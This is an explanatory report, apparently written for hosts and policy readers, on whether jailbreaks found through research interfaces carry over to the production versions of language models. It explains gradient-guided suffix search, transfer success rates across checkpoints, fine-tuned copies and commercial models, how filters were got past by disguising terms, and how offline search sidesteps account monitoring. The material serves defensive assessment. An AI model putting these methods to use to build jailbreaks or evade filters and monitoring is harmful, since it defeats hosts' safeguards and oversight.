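# Do attacks found through deep research access work on the deployed version of the same model?

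## Research access, production deployments and what transfer means

A large language model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and the software that runs them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and let other people use the models over the internet. A company that does this is the model's host. It runs the model on its own servers and decides who may do what with it. Most people use the production deployment, where the model comes with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), filters, safety classifiers (separate models that check inputs or outputs and can block them) and account monitoring.

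Researchers who study why a model gives false answers, or whether its refusals would hold up against a determined attacker, may want to see the probabilities the model assigns to each word, or to change numbers in its inner layers and watch what happens. A research interface is a remote service that gives outsiders this deeper access without handing over the weights. The worry is that this access also helps people find attacks, and that those attacks work on the public version of the same model.

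Shevlane (2022) named the general arrangement in *Structured Access*. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. The controls are meant to stop the user from doing harm with the system and from modifying or copying it to escape the restrictions. Shevlane starts from the idea that a weights file is both information and a tool. Publishing the file gives away both, while running the model in the cloud lets the developer share only the tool, limit how people use it, and withdraw access later. Shevlane already suggested letting academics run interpretability tests (studies of how a model works inside) on an otherwise private model.

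Shevlane also observed that nobody can take back information once they have shared it, and that recipients can easily pass it on. The remark was about details of AI systems, such as code and weights, but it also applies to attacks. If a host closes a researcher's account on a research interface, the researcher still has any attack text they found there. So an interface could protect the weights perfectly and still let out harmful text, if that text works outside the interface.

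### The ladder of signals

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what access outside researchers need. They reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers. They found that limited access had led people to drop some projects, though sampling text was enough for many evaluations at the time. They sorted access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background material such as training data. Finer levels of access are more useful for thinking about attacks, and one example can illustrate most of them. Suppose a researcher has a request that the model refuses and wants to know what would make it comply.

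A researcher with black-box access sees only the model's text output. If the model refuses a prompt and then refuses a reworded version, nothing in the second reply shows whether the new wording came any closer to working.

With log-probabilities, a researcher can tell whether rewording a prompt made a compliant answer more likely, even if the model still refuses. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the first word of a compliant answer had a probability of 1% under the old wording and has 3% under the new one. Its log-probability has risen from about −4.6 to −3.5, and the researcher can keep rewording the prompt to try to raise it further.

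Training loss carries much the same information by another route, although Bucknall and Trager do not list it separately. When someone trains a model on an example, the service may report how badly the model predicted the wanted answer. For a request x and an answer of n tokens y₁ … yₙ, the usual loss is

L = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is the average log-probability of the answer with its sign reversed. A host that hides log-probabilities but reports losses has therefore hidden less than it may think, and a study of Google's Gemini fine-tuning service turned on this signal.

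Activations are the numbers a model computes in its inner layers while it processes text. A researcher who can read them might compare the activations for requests the model refuses with those for requests it answers, and find a pattern that appears before the model starts writing its refusal.

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input or the weights would most change the loss. A researcher who has only log-probabilities must try each replacement word to learn its effect, whereas one gradient calculation gives rough estimates for many replacements at once, so the search can start with the promising ones.

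Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or removing from its activations while it runs. In a small example from *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the opening "The truth is the" and set three of its neurons to a high value. The model then produced "lie" instead of "truth".

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on examples the researcher chooses. Examples of legal drafting might make the model better at drafting, but other examples can weaken its refusals. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that commercial fine-tuning services can fail to guard against this.

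White-box access gives a full view of a model's weights, activations and gradients. Grey-box access covers everything between that and access to text alone. Later proposals for outside evaluators simplify the range to three levels, AL1 to AL3.

### What existing interfaces expose

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service with funding from the US National Science Foundation, offers nearly every level of model access. Researchers write an experiment with its Python library, NNsight, which turns the code into an intervention graph, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' term for a description of which internal values to read and which to overwrite. NDIF's servers insert the graph into the model's computation and return the values the researcher asked to save. The library also supports gradients, weight updates and training loops. Users edit a copy of the parameters, so their changes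 do not affect the model for others. According to NDIF's *Get Started* page, anyone who registers for a key can use Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models in several sizes for free.

All of these are open-weight models, though, so attackers can download them and run the same experiments in private. The interface therefore adds to the risk mostly by saving attackers hardware. That saving can be large, since Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that just running a model of 530 billion parameters takes a terabyte of memory, but the interface does not expose models that outsiders could not already inspect. NDIF gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could technically offer the same design while keeping their parameters secret, and they describe a comparable system, Garçon, that Anthropic built for its own researchers.

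Public commercial services expose much less, and OpenAI's now expose less than they used to. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, still lists an option that returns the log-probability of each output token, though support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove this option whenever reasoning, the work a model does before it answers, is switched on. GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off, so neither returns log-probabilities. Reasoning can be switched off in three other models in the family, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

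OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it as unsupported for that model. For models that do support it, OpenAI's *Deprecations* states that organisations that had never used the service could no longer start from May 7, 2026, and that remaining customers cannot create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Attack studies that relied on log-probabilities or fine-tuning therefore describe the service as it was when the researchers tested it, and readers should check whether the feature used is still available.

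The ladder's order does not match how freely hosts provide each signal. For years, OpenAI let ordinary developers pay to alter a model through fine-tuning, while commercial services generally did not let users view activations, even though viewing them leaves the model unchanged.

### From a finding to an input

A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get a model to do something its safety training is meant to prevent. One way to build a jailbreak is to add an adversarial suffix to a request. The suffix is a string, found by automated search, that makes the model comply. In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually a third party, hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's.

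Attacks that steal information about the model are a separate problem. Reuel and colleagues mention that researchers have worked out a model's hidden dimension, a measure of its internal size, from its output scores, but they leave open how practical a threat this is. This leak happens at the interface itself, so there is no question of whether it transfers to production.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections found through deep research access do work on the deployed version of the same model. Attacks on the deployed version are limited because public users can only send it inputs and cannot set a neuron to a value they choose. GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images, and some other OpenAI models also accept audio. Developers who build on a model can write standing instructions for it. A model with web search or control of a computer also takes in pages written by strangers, which can contain prompt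 injections.

A search over wordings, whether log-probabilities, losses or gradients guide it, produces text that anyone can paste into the production deployment. Steering and fine-tuning produce an altered model that exists only on the research interface. To carry the truth-and-lie edit over to the public version of a model, an attacker would need ordinary text that drives the same three neurons to similar values or has the same effect by another path. The edit alone does not show whether such text exists or how hard it would be to find. Reading activations falls between these cases, since it can show an attacker what to aim for, but the attacker must still search for an input that achieves it.

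A researcher who removes a model's refusals by editing its activations has learned something about how refusal works inside the model. But the result is not evidence about what a member of the public can do until someone finds an input that has the same effect.

### What an attack transfers to

An attack transfers when it works on a system other than the one it was found on. Transfer in this sense covers three situations that writers often fail to distinguish.

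A host may serve the same weights both through a research interface and to the public. If an attack works through the research interface but fails on the public version, the cause must be something outside the model, such as the system prompt, the classifiers or the monitoring. A host faces this case when it considers opening a research interface to its current product.

The attack may instead move to a closely related model, such as another checkpoint (a saved version of the weights from a different point in training), a compressed copy that takes less compute to run, or a version with further fine-tuning. Research interfaces often supply such models on purpose. Bucknall and Trager recommend access to "model families", sets of models that differ in one respect, such as size or amount of fine-tuning, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises checkpoints on demand.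 A research copy and a public copy that start with identical weights can also become different models. Reuel and colleagues report that hosts frequently update commercial models during deployment, often without notice, so the two copies may no longer match a month later. The public version may also be retired. OpenAI will withdraw the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its developer service on December 11, 2026, and from then on an attack found on that version will be useful against OpenAI's service only if it also works on a successor.

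Transfer between unrelated models is a separate case, in which an attacker develops an attack on an open-weight model and tries it on another company's closed model. This requires neither a research interface nor permission from the closed model's host. Success rates for this kind of transfer belong in the baseline, as a measure of what attackers can already do. They provide little direct evidence of what a research interface would add.

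Distillation makes this distinction less clear, because an attacker with only text access can train a new model on the replies of a closed one. Reuel and colleagues point out that attacks built on such imitations can work against production models. The imitation shares no weights with its target but may share much of its behaviour. For a host, it also counts as part of the baseline, because text access is enough to make one.

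### Success rates and their controls

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack gets the intended output. Prompt injection can be fairly straightforward to score, because the model either took the planted action or didn't. Jailbreaks are harder to score. A crude scorer looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts every other reply as a success, including rambling and wrong answers. In stricter scoring, a person or a second model judges whether the reply would help with the request. The two methods can give very different rates for the same replies, so rates from different studies can rarely be compared directly.

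The number of tries matters as much. A model's output is partly random, and a request that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The same attack can therefore be accurately reported as succeeding 5% of the time per try or 64% of the time over 20 tries.

The raw rate after transfer also misleads because it seems to show that gradients opened a way into the public model. In an invented example, a model refuses 100 requests on a research interface. A researcher uses gradients to find a suffix for each request; 70 of the suffixes work there, and 30 of those also work in production. Transfer could be reported as 30% of all requests or as 43% of the attacks that worked on the research interface, and either figure would give the same impression.

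Suppose the same 100 requests go to production without a suffix and 12 get an answer, because the system prompt differs or because the model doesn't refuse borderline requests every time. Those 12 points are not due to the attack. A random-search control then gives a second searcher the same number of candidate suffixes and tries, but the searcher picks candidates at random instead of using gradients. If the control gets 24 answers, the gradients contributed 6 of the 30 points. With 100 cases in each arm, and treating the arms as independent, the standard error of that difference is also about 6 points, so the data could not distinguish the gradients' contribution from zero.

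The control should leave out whichever signals are being tested. If a host already exposes log-probabilities and wants to learn what gradients add, the random searcher should keep the log-probabilities. The searcher should have only text if the host wants to learn what any internal signal adds to the chat window. Reuel and colleagues list this comparison of grey-box access with the black-box baseline as an open research problem. A host also needs to know the success rate of the best attack that people can already mount without the interface, measured on the same requests and with the same scoring.

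## Theory: why an attack should or should not carry over to the same model in production

The simplest argument that attacks carry over is that a language model is a fixed calculation. Given weights θ and the full sequence of input tokens x, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Repeating this step gives each possible reply y a probability p_θ(y | x) that depends only on θ and x. If the research interface and the production deployment run the same weights on the same tokens, they compute the same probabilities, so an attack that works on one should work on the other.

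An attack "works" in production here if it succeeds as often there as on the research interface. One that gets a compliant reply 40% of the time on the research interface should also get one 40% of the time in production, though individual replies may differ. How the researcher found the attack text doesn't matter, so withholding gradients from the public does not protect the production model from an attack already found using gradients on the same weights.

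Usually at least one premise of this argument is false, and anyone who expects an attack to fail in production has to identify which one. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether companies that host open-weight models run what they advertise. It tests a "served model instance", which consists of the model family, the checkpoint, the numerical precision, the settings for choosing words and running the servers, and the conventions of the service. A change in any of these can change the output. The argument also leaves out the safeguards around the model in a production deployment.

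### What production changes

In production, a user writes only part of x. The host's software adds the system prompt and a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the research interface passes raw text to the model, an attack developed there is fitted to a different sequence from the one the model receives in production. A suffix found by automated search may depend on its exact surroundings, probably more than a persuasive request in ordinary sentences does. A search that works directly on tokens may also end with a sequence that no typed text produces, so pasting its text into a chat window gives the model different tokens. A host can remove most of these differences by offering the production template and system prompt on its research interface, which researchers may well want for realism.

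A lower sampling temperature can help or hurt an attack, because it makes the likeliest tokens even more likely. At a temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model under attack opens its reply with agreement 40% of the time and with a refusal 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, agreement falls to about 31%, and at zero the model always refuses. If the attack had instead raised agreement to 60% at a temperature of 1, the model would always agree at zero.

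Many hosts also cut off unlikely tokens. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude's servers sampled only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. An attack might raise the probability of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A researcher who can see log-probabilities would count this as clear progress, but the opening may still fall below the cut-off and never appear in production.

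Numerical differences are harder to remove, because computers store a model's numbers at limited precision and hosts often compress the weights further to save money. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The lab's main explanation, as relayed in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), is that a result can depend on how the server groups different users' requests into batches. The type and number of processors also matter, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

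Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured the effect of one such difference, the number format. They ran small open models at temperature zero in two common 16-bit formats, with the same prompts on the same hardware. Depending on the model and benchmark, 49% to 100% of prompts led to different text. The differences began where the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores, so they weaken the identity argument less than these percentages suggest. In a test on 100 maths problems, the median gap between those two scores was about 0.00001 for prompts whose outputs diverged and about 5.9 for matched prompts whose outputs agreed.

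Even when the text differed, the result was often the same. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solves about half of one coding benchmark, gave identical text in both formats on 26% of the problems, but its programs had the same pass-or-fail result on 98%. Its maths answers were less stable, with 19% switching between right and wrong. Du and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, but their mechanism suggests that an attack would survive a change of format if it makes the model much more likely to agree than to refuse, and might not if the two are almost equally likely.

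Hosts also make mistakes. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware. In August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Another bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. A researcher who tested an attack in that period could have seen it fail in production for reasons unrelated to safety.

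Later training changes the model's weights. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) built a statistical test of whether two sets of outputs come from the same model. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B lightly on 1,000 examples. After a single pass through the data, the test detected the change more often than not, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Light training on one subject can therefore shift a model's behaviour on others. But an attack may still work after such a shift, and only experiments on successive versions can show how well attacks carry over.

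An update is more likely to break an attack if the host trains against that attack. Before publishing *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) told the companies about their jailbreaks. They expected the published examples to stop working but doubted that blocking them would solve the underlying problem.

Input filters and safety classifiers can stop an attack without changing the model's probabilities. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found what appeared to be a content filter on Claude's chat interface, which blocked some requests before the model processed them. Claude's developer service did not have the filter, so a request blocked in the chat interface could still reach the model there. They sometimes got past the filter by disguising key terms. They argued that a filter only gives the attacker a second thing to fool, and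 that detectors of this kind had always failed in image recognition.

That argument is strongest when the attacker can search against the classifier as well as the model. If a research interface exposes only the model, the researcher learns nothing about the classifier and has to test finished attacks in production, where each try reveals only whether the host blocked it. If the interface also reports the classifier's scores, the researcher can search for text that gets past both. Zou and colleagues' experience with a 2023 filter is weak evidence of how well current classifiers would work in either case.

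Account monitoring mostly limits how many attempts an attacker can make. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2017), an early study of attacks on online image classifiers, notes that an attacker who sends many queries is easy to detect, although several colluding users could split the queries among themselves. Research access weakens this safeguard because the attacker can search for an attack on the research interface, then send the finished attack to production in a single request. The host can still monitor the search, and on a research interface it may know who is doing it.

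### Attack search as optimisation

An attacker's search for a jailbreak can be written as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a target reply y* of n tokens and looks for the input x that minimises

L(x) = −log p_θ(y* | x).

Apart from the division by n, this is the training loss from the previous section, but the attacker changes the text instead of the weights. Zou and colleagues used only the opening of a compliant reply as the target, because a model that begins by agreeing will often go on to comply. The loss is therefore only a proxy for compliance. A model can agree in its first sentence and refuse in its second, or comply in words other than the target.

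The search is hard because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token suffixes, far too many to try. An attacker can instead start from one suffix and improve it one token at a time. With ten positions and 100,000 possible tokens, there are about a million single changes at each step, and how much work it takes to find a good one depends on what the attacker can see.

An attacker who sees only the model's text learns from each try whether the model complied. If a change to the attack raises the chance of compliance from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the attacker would still need about 1,000 tries on average to see one success. Partial compliance or a softer refusal can hint at progress but isn't a reliable measure of it.

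A loss or a log-probability would show that improvement after one query for each version. But each query scores only one candidate, so checking every possible single-token change would still take about a million queries per step.

A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. Let gᵢ be the gradient at position i, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. If the attacker replaces the current token a with another token v, then

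L(x with v at position i) ≈ L(x) + gᵢ[v] − gᵢ[a].

The estimates are rough because the formula holds only for small changes, and swapping a whole token is a large one. Greedy coordinate gradient search, the method Zou and colleagues introduced, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. It then computes the true loss for a random sample of the shortlisted swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

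The search method can matter as much as the signal. Greedy coordinate gradient search and AutoPrompt, an older method, both rank replacements by gradient, but AutoPrompt considers only one position at each step. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates per step and tried to make Vicuna-7B, a small open model, produce exact strings of text. Greedy coordinate gradient search succeeded for 88% of the strings, AutoPrompt for 25%, and two other methods for none.

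In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and also found that more information from a model did not always lead to better attacks. They built a new attack for services that report confidence scores for the few most likely labels. It beat earlier attacks for that setting but did worse than existing attacks that use only the top label. Researchers had probably put less work into using the scores. The scores cannot have made the best possible attack weaker, because an attacker can always ignore them.

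Signals such as gradients make it easier to find an input that works on the production model, but they don't change which inputs work. An attacker with text access and unlimited tries could in principle find any suffix that a gradient search finds, so withholding gradients protects the model only by making the search harder.

An attack may not carry over if the researcher found it by searching outside the space of text. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A research interface might let users enter embeddings directly, including ones that match no token. Zou and colleagues remark that such attacks were relatively easy to build, but that the results usually have no matching text and public services generally do not accept embeddings. Researchers who experiment with activations face the same problem of turning a finding into text.

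### Transfer between different models

When the weights differ, the identity argument no longer applies, but attacks often carry over anyway. Papernot and colleagues showed this with image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded images of handwritten digits, and each service trained a model on them without revealing its weights. They then sent images to these models and used only the returned labels to train a substitute that imitated them. With full access to the substitute, they used its gradients to alter further images while keeping the digits readable to a person.

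MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the altered images. Amazon's misclassified 96.19% and Google's 88.94%, each attacked using a substitute model trained on 800 queries. All three models misclassified only about 5% to 8% of ordinary test images, so the alterations caused most of the errors.

It is easy to read too much into these figures. Any wrong digit counted as a success, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of reply. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom, 2025) also reports that common mistakes had inflated published results for attacks on image classifiers. Papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but such attacks were less effective when Wu and colleagues tried them on real cloud services. Papernot and colleagues tested real services, so their result does not depend on extrapolating from a laboratory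 model, but it concerns a simple task and the classifiers of the time.

The older explanation for this kind of transfer is that different models learn shared features. Zou and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that attacks exploit patterns that do help a model predict the right label but that small changes to the input can reverse. Models trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so an input that exploits them can fool several models. Consistent with this, Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their substitute models correlated with those of the models they imitated. Zou and colleagues also found that suffixes developed on Vicuna worked better on OpenAI's models than on Claude, and suspected that shared features were the reason, since Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

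This explanation matters much less when the research interface and production share weights, because they then share every feature, including any that no other model has. Zou and colleagues found that the success of their suffixes on other companies' models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the source models did not get worse. The later steps seem to have exploited quirks of the source models. A target with the same weights has the same quirks, so an attacker has less reason to stop early. Success rates between unrelated models therefore probably understate how well an attack would carry over from a research interface to the same weights in production, before any filters act. Those rates become more relevant as later training makes the two sets of weights differ more.

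### A chained estimate

A host might estimate the success rate in production by multiplying. In an illustrative case, 80% of attacks work on the research interface. Of those, 90% survive the change of template and sampling, 90% of the survivors still work after later training, and 30% of the remainder get past the filters:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.19.

About 19% of the attacks work in production. The filters account for most of the fall, since about 65% would work without them. The filters would also stop some attacks that people find without the interface, so 19% is not the marginal risk added by the interface.

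Multiplying the rates is exact if the host measures each one on the attacks that survived the earlier steps. Testing each change separately on all the attacks that worked on the research interface would often be easier. But multiplying those rates assumes that an attack's chance of surviving one change doesn't depend on whether it survives another, and this can be badly wrong.

Suppose 80 of 100 attacks work on the research interface. When each change is tested separately, 72 of the 80 still work with the new template, 72 still work after the later training, and 24 get past the filters. If those 24 also work with the other two changes, the production rate is 24%. But if the template stops eight of them and the training stops another eight, the rate is 8%. Both rates are consistent with the separate measurements.

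Both kinds of dependence are plausible. An attack that makes agreement far more likely than refusal may survive both a new template and later training for that reason, and multiplying would then give too low a figure. But a long automated search may produce text that works robustly on the model and looks strange enough for a filter to catch, while more natural wording passes the filter and fails after a little retraining. In that case, multiplying would give too high a figure. The calculation also leaves out the 20 attacks that failed on the research interface, some of which might work under production settings.

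Attackers can try several attacks and choose them deliberately. If each of five attacks had an independent 19% chance of working, at least one would work about 66% of the time. But trying more attacks adds almost nothing if the filter catches them all for the same reason. An attacker who learns what the filter misses can also raise the 30% chance of getting past it, so a host that measured this rate on attacks that weren't designed to evade its filter may later see it rise.

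## Experiments with optimised text attacks on open models

Open models let researchers measure some of the rates used in a chained estimate. A researcher with the weights of two models can find attacks on one (the source) and try them on the other (the target), using the same requests and scoring. The two may be copies of one model or come from different companies. Most of these experiments use greedy coordinate gradient search to find suffixes that make a model more likely to start its reply by agreeing to the request.

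### Small changes to the same model

An attack can stop working on the same weights if someone alters a few of its characters. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) cites a 2023 finding by Robey and colleagues that many attacks are sensitive to such edits. Robey and colleagues used this sensitivity to build a defence, SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes by how the model responds to most of them.

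Suppose an attack always works when its text is intact, but works on only 20% of randomly changed copies. If the host makes ten copies and changes each one independently, the attack works on six or more of them about 0.6% of the time. So an attack could succeed every time on a research interface and almost never in production, even though the weights are identical. The protection is weaker against an attacker who searches for text that still works after the changes. A few misspellings may also do little to weaken a jailbreak written in ordinary sentences.

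Hosts compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision, for example with 4 bits per number instead of 16, which changes the model but not the attack text. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) reports how well attacks developed on a full-precision model worked on a version compressed with AWQ, a common method. Hand-written jailbreaks worked about as often on the compressed version as on the original, but two automated methods did much worse. These were PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and AutoDAN, which uses the source model's loss to choose among many variants of a prompt.

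Some of that fall may come from selection. Automated methods revise a prompt until the source model complies, so some finished prompts probably succeeded by chance and would fail on a second try, even on the source model. Rerunning the finished prompts on the source model would show how much of the fall is due to compression.

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) asked whether a suffix could work on a compressed model while the full-precision model refuses. They searched for a suffix that would push the 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, towards refusal and the 4-bit version towards compliance. They developed it on 24 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, and tested it on 426 others.

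Without the suffix, the 16-bit model complied with 153 of the 426 requests and the 4-bit model with 188. With the suffix, the 16-bit model complied with 139 and the 4-bit model with 197. The gap between them grew from 8 to 14 percentage points, mostly because the 16-bit model refused more often. The 4-bit model's nine extra replies could be due to chance. A cruder scorer, which only checked for refusal phrases, put the 4-bit model's compliance at 80% with the suffix and 46% without it. Many of the 4-bit model's replies opened agreeably but contained nothing harmful.

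The experiment shows that the same text can affect a model differently at two precisions, but the difference was modest even though Agnihotri and colleagues deliberately searched for it. An attacker who develops an ordinary suffix on the full-precision model has no reason to exploit this difference. Agnihotri and colleagues did not test how well such suffixes carry over to the compressed version, or whether some work only at full precision.

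Anyone who does test it will need a control without the suffix, because compression alone raised compliance with the plain requests from 36% to 44%.

### Neighbouring checkpoints

The clearest measurements across checkpoints come from attacks that use images. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that take images and text. They used gradients to alter an image until the model would answer harmful requests that came with it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the replies were.

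The images always worked on the models they were developed against and almost never on any other. An image was no more likely to work on another model when the two models shared a language model or an image-processing component, or when it was developed against eight models at once. Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for cases where an attack would transfer more easily.

In one experiment, researchers developed an attack image on a model trained for one pass through its data, then tried it on later checkpoints of the same model. The source model scored about 87.5% under the attack. The score fell as training continued, reaching about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% for a model under no attack. Only about 10 points of the attack's effect remained, even though the later training used the same data.

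In another case, four models started from identical components and were trained on overlapping data. An image developed on the first raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. But the image did not transfer at all to another model that started from the same components and was trained in two stages instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues had no firm explanation for this.

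An attacker does much better with access to several models closely related to the target. When Schaeffer and colleagues developed an image against eight near-identical models, it reached almost the maximum score on a held-out ninth. The model with two-stage training was again the exception. If a research interface offers the "model families" that Bucknall and Trager recommend, an attacker could use them to find inputs that still work after an update.

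These results may exaggerate how fragile text attacks are. An image has many thousands of values that a search can adjust finely, whereas a suffix might have twenty tokens, so an image attack can probably be fitted more closely to the quirks of one model. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast their failures to transfer image attacks with the text attacks that did transfer between language models. The amount of training also matters. Their later checkpoints had gone through up to two further full passes of training, and a host's routine update might change the weights by much less or much more.

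### Fine-tuned descendants

Many companies fine-tune an open model for their own purpose and keep the result private. An attacker can download the original model but may be unable to query the fine-tuned version while preparing the attack. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this case with eight open chat models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma models. They fine-tuned each one separately on five datasets of general instructions, code or maths, which gave 40 fine-tuned models. For the test requests, they used 100 items from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues compiled.

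Suffixes that Tan and colleagues developed directly on the descendants worked on 30% to 70% of the requests, depending on the parent. Suffixes they developed on the parent and then used on the descendants worked on 9% to 40%. Averaged over the eight parents, the success rate was about 50% for direct attacks and 22% for transferred ones. AutoDAN's success rate fell less, from about 60% to 37%.

Tan and colleagues count a success only when a prompt works on both parent and descendant, and they divide by all the prompts, including those that never worked on the parent. If a search succeeds on half the requests and all of those suffixes also work on the descendant, the transfer rate by this measure is 50%. Their result therefore doesn't show that 78% of working suffixes failed to transfer.

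Suffixes usually transferred better from a model's own parent than from other models. Tan and colleagues also tried suffixes made without knowledge of the parent, using Zou and colleagues' multi-model method. For six of the eight parents, these did worse than suffixes developed on the parent. Llama-2-7B was a clear exception, as the multi-model suffixes worked on 40% of requests to its descendants, compared with 24% for suffixes developed on Llama-2-7B itself.

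An attacker can also search for attacks that are likely to transfer. Tan and colleagues made several descendants of the parent model, recorded which attacks transferred to them, and trained a simple classifier to predict transfer from the parent's activations. For Llama-2-7B, classifiers using activations from the deeper layers were right at least about 75% of the time on a descendant not used in their training. Tan and colleagues then used such classifiers to guide a new search. The resulting attacks succeeded on an average of 76% of requests to descendants not used in the search.

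That is higher than the 50% for suffixes developed directly on the descendants, but the two figures come from different search methods, so they don't show that access to the parent is better than access to the target. The guided search evolves a population of prompts much as AutoDAN does, and AutoDAN with full access to the descendants beat it for four of the eight parents. The better comparison is with AutoDAN prompts transferred from the parent, which succeeded 37% of the time on average. Using the activations and the home-made descendants about doubled that rate.

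None of the five datasets Tan and colleagues used for fine-tuning was meant to teach refusals. If a host's own updates include safety training, attacks would probably still work less often than in these experiments. But harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so in some of the successful attacks on fine-tuned models, the model might have complied without the attack.

### Unrelated models and the Vicuna result

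The best-known evidence that suffixes transfer is from 2023, when Zou and colleagues moved suffixes from small open models to commercial ones. They reported success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Their detailed results, for 388 harmful requests, give slightly different figures:

| What they sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
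| The request, asking for an agreeable opening | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| The better of two suffixes from Vicuna models | 34.3% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 1.3% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% |

The well-known numbers come from the last row, which measures many-candidate transfer: a request counts as a success if at least one of four suffixes worked. In one-shot transfer, where the attacker sends one prepared text, the best single short suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. Both rates are well above the controls, so the suffixes did transfer. But the controls had only one try each, and a fair control for the last row would have allowed four different plain wordings.

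A host can use the one-shot rate to estimate how likely a given text is to work in production, but the many-candidate rate is closer to what a patient attacker can achieve.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used log-probabilities to develop an attack on GPT-4, then tried it on Claude models. With 100 restarts, it succeeded on close to 100% of requests to Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet. On Claude 2.0, the success rate ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on the number of restarts and how they divided the prompt between the system and user messages. On Claude 2.1, the rate was 0% in every setting.

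Adapting an attack slightly to the target model can help as much as trying more candidates. A member of Zou's team reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked. An attacker with access to the production model may therefore be able to repair an attack that fails at first.

Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which made it a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this may have helped the suffixes work on GPT-3.5. It can't be the whole explanation, because at least one of the four suffixes also worked on 47.9% of requests to an early Claude model and 66.0% of requests to Google's PaLM 2, and Vicuna was not a copy of either. The PaLM 2 figure is inflated, though, because Zou and colleagues checked eight replies to each prompt. They proposed making similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4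 to see whether attacks on those models improved.

### Replications

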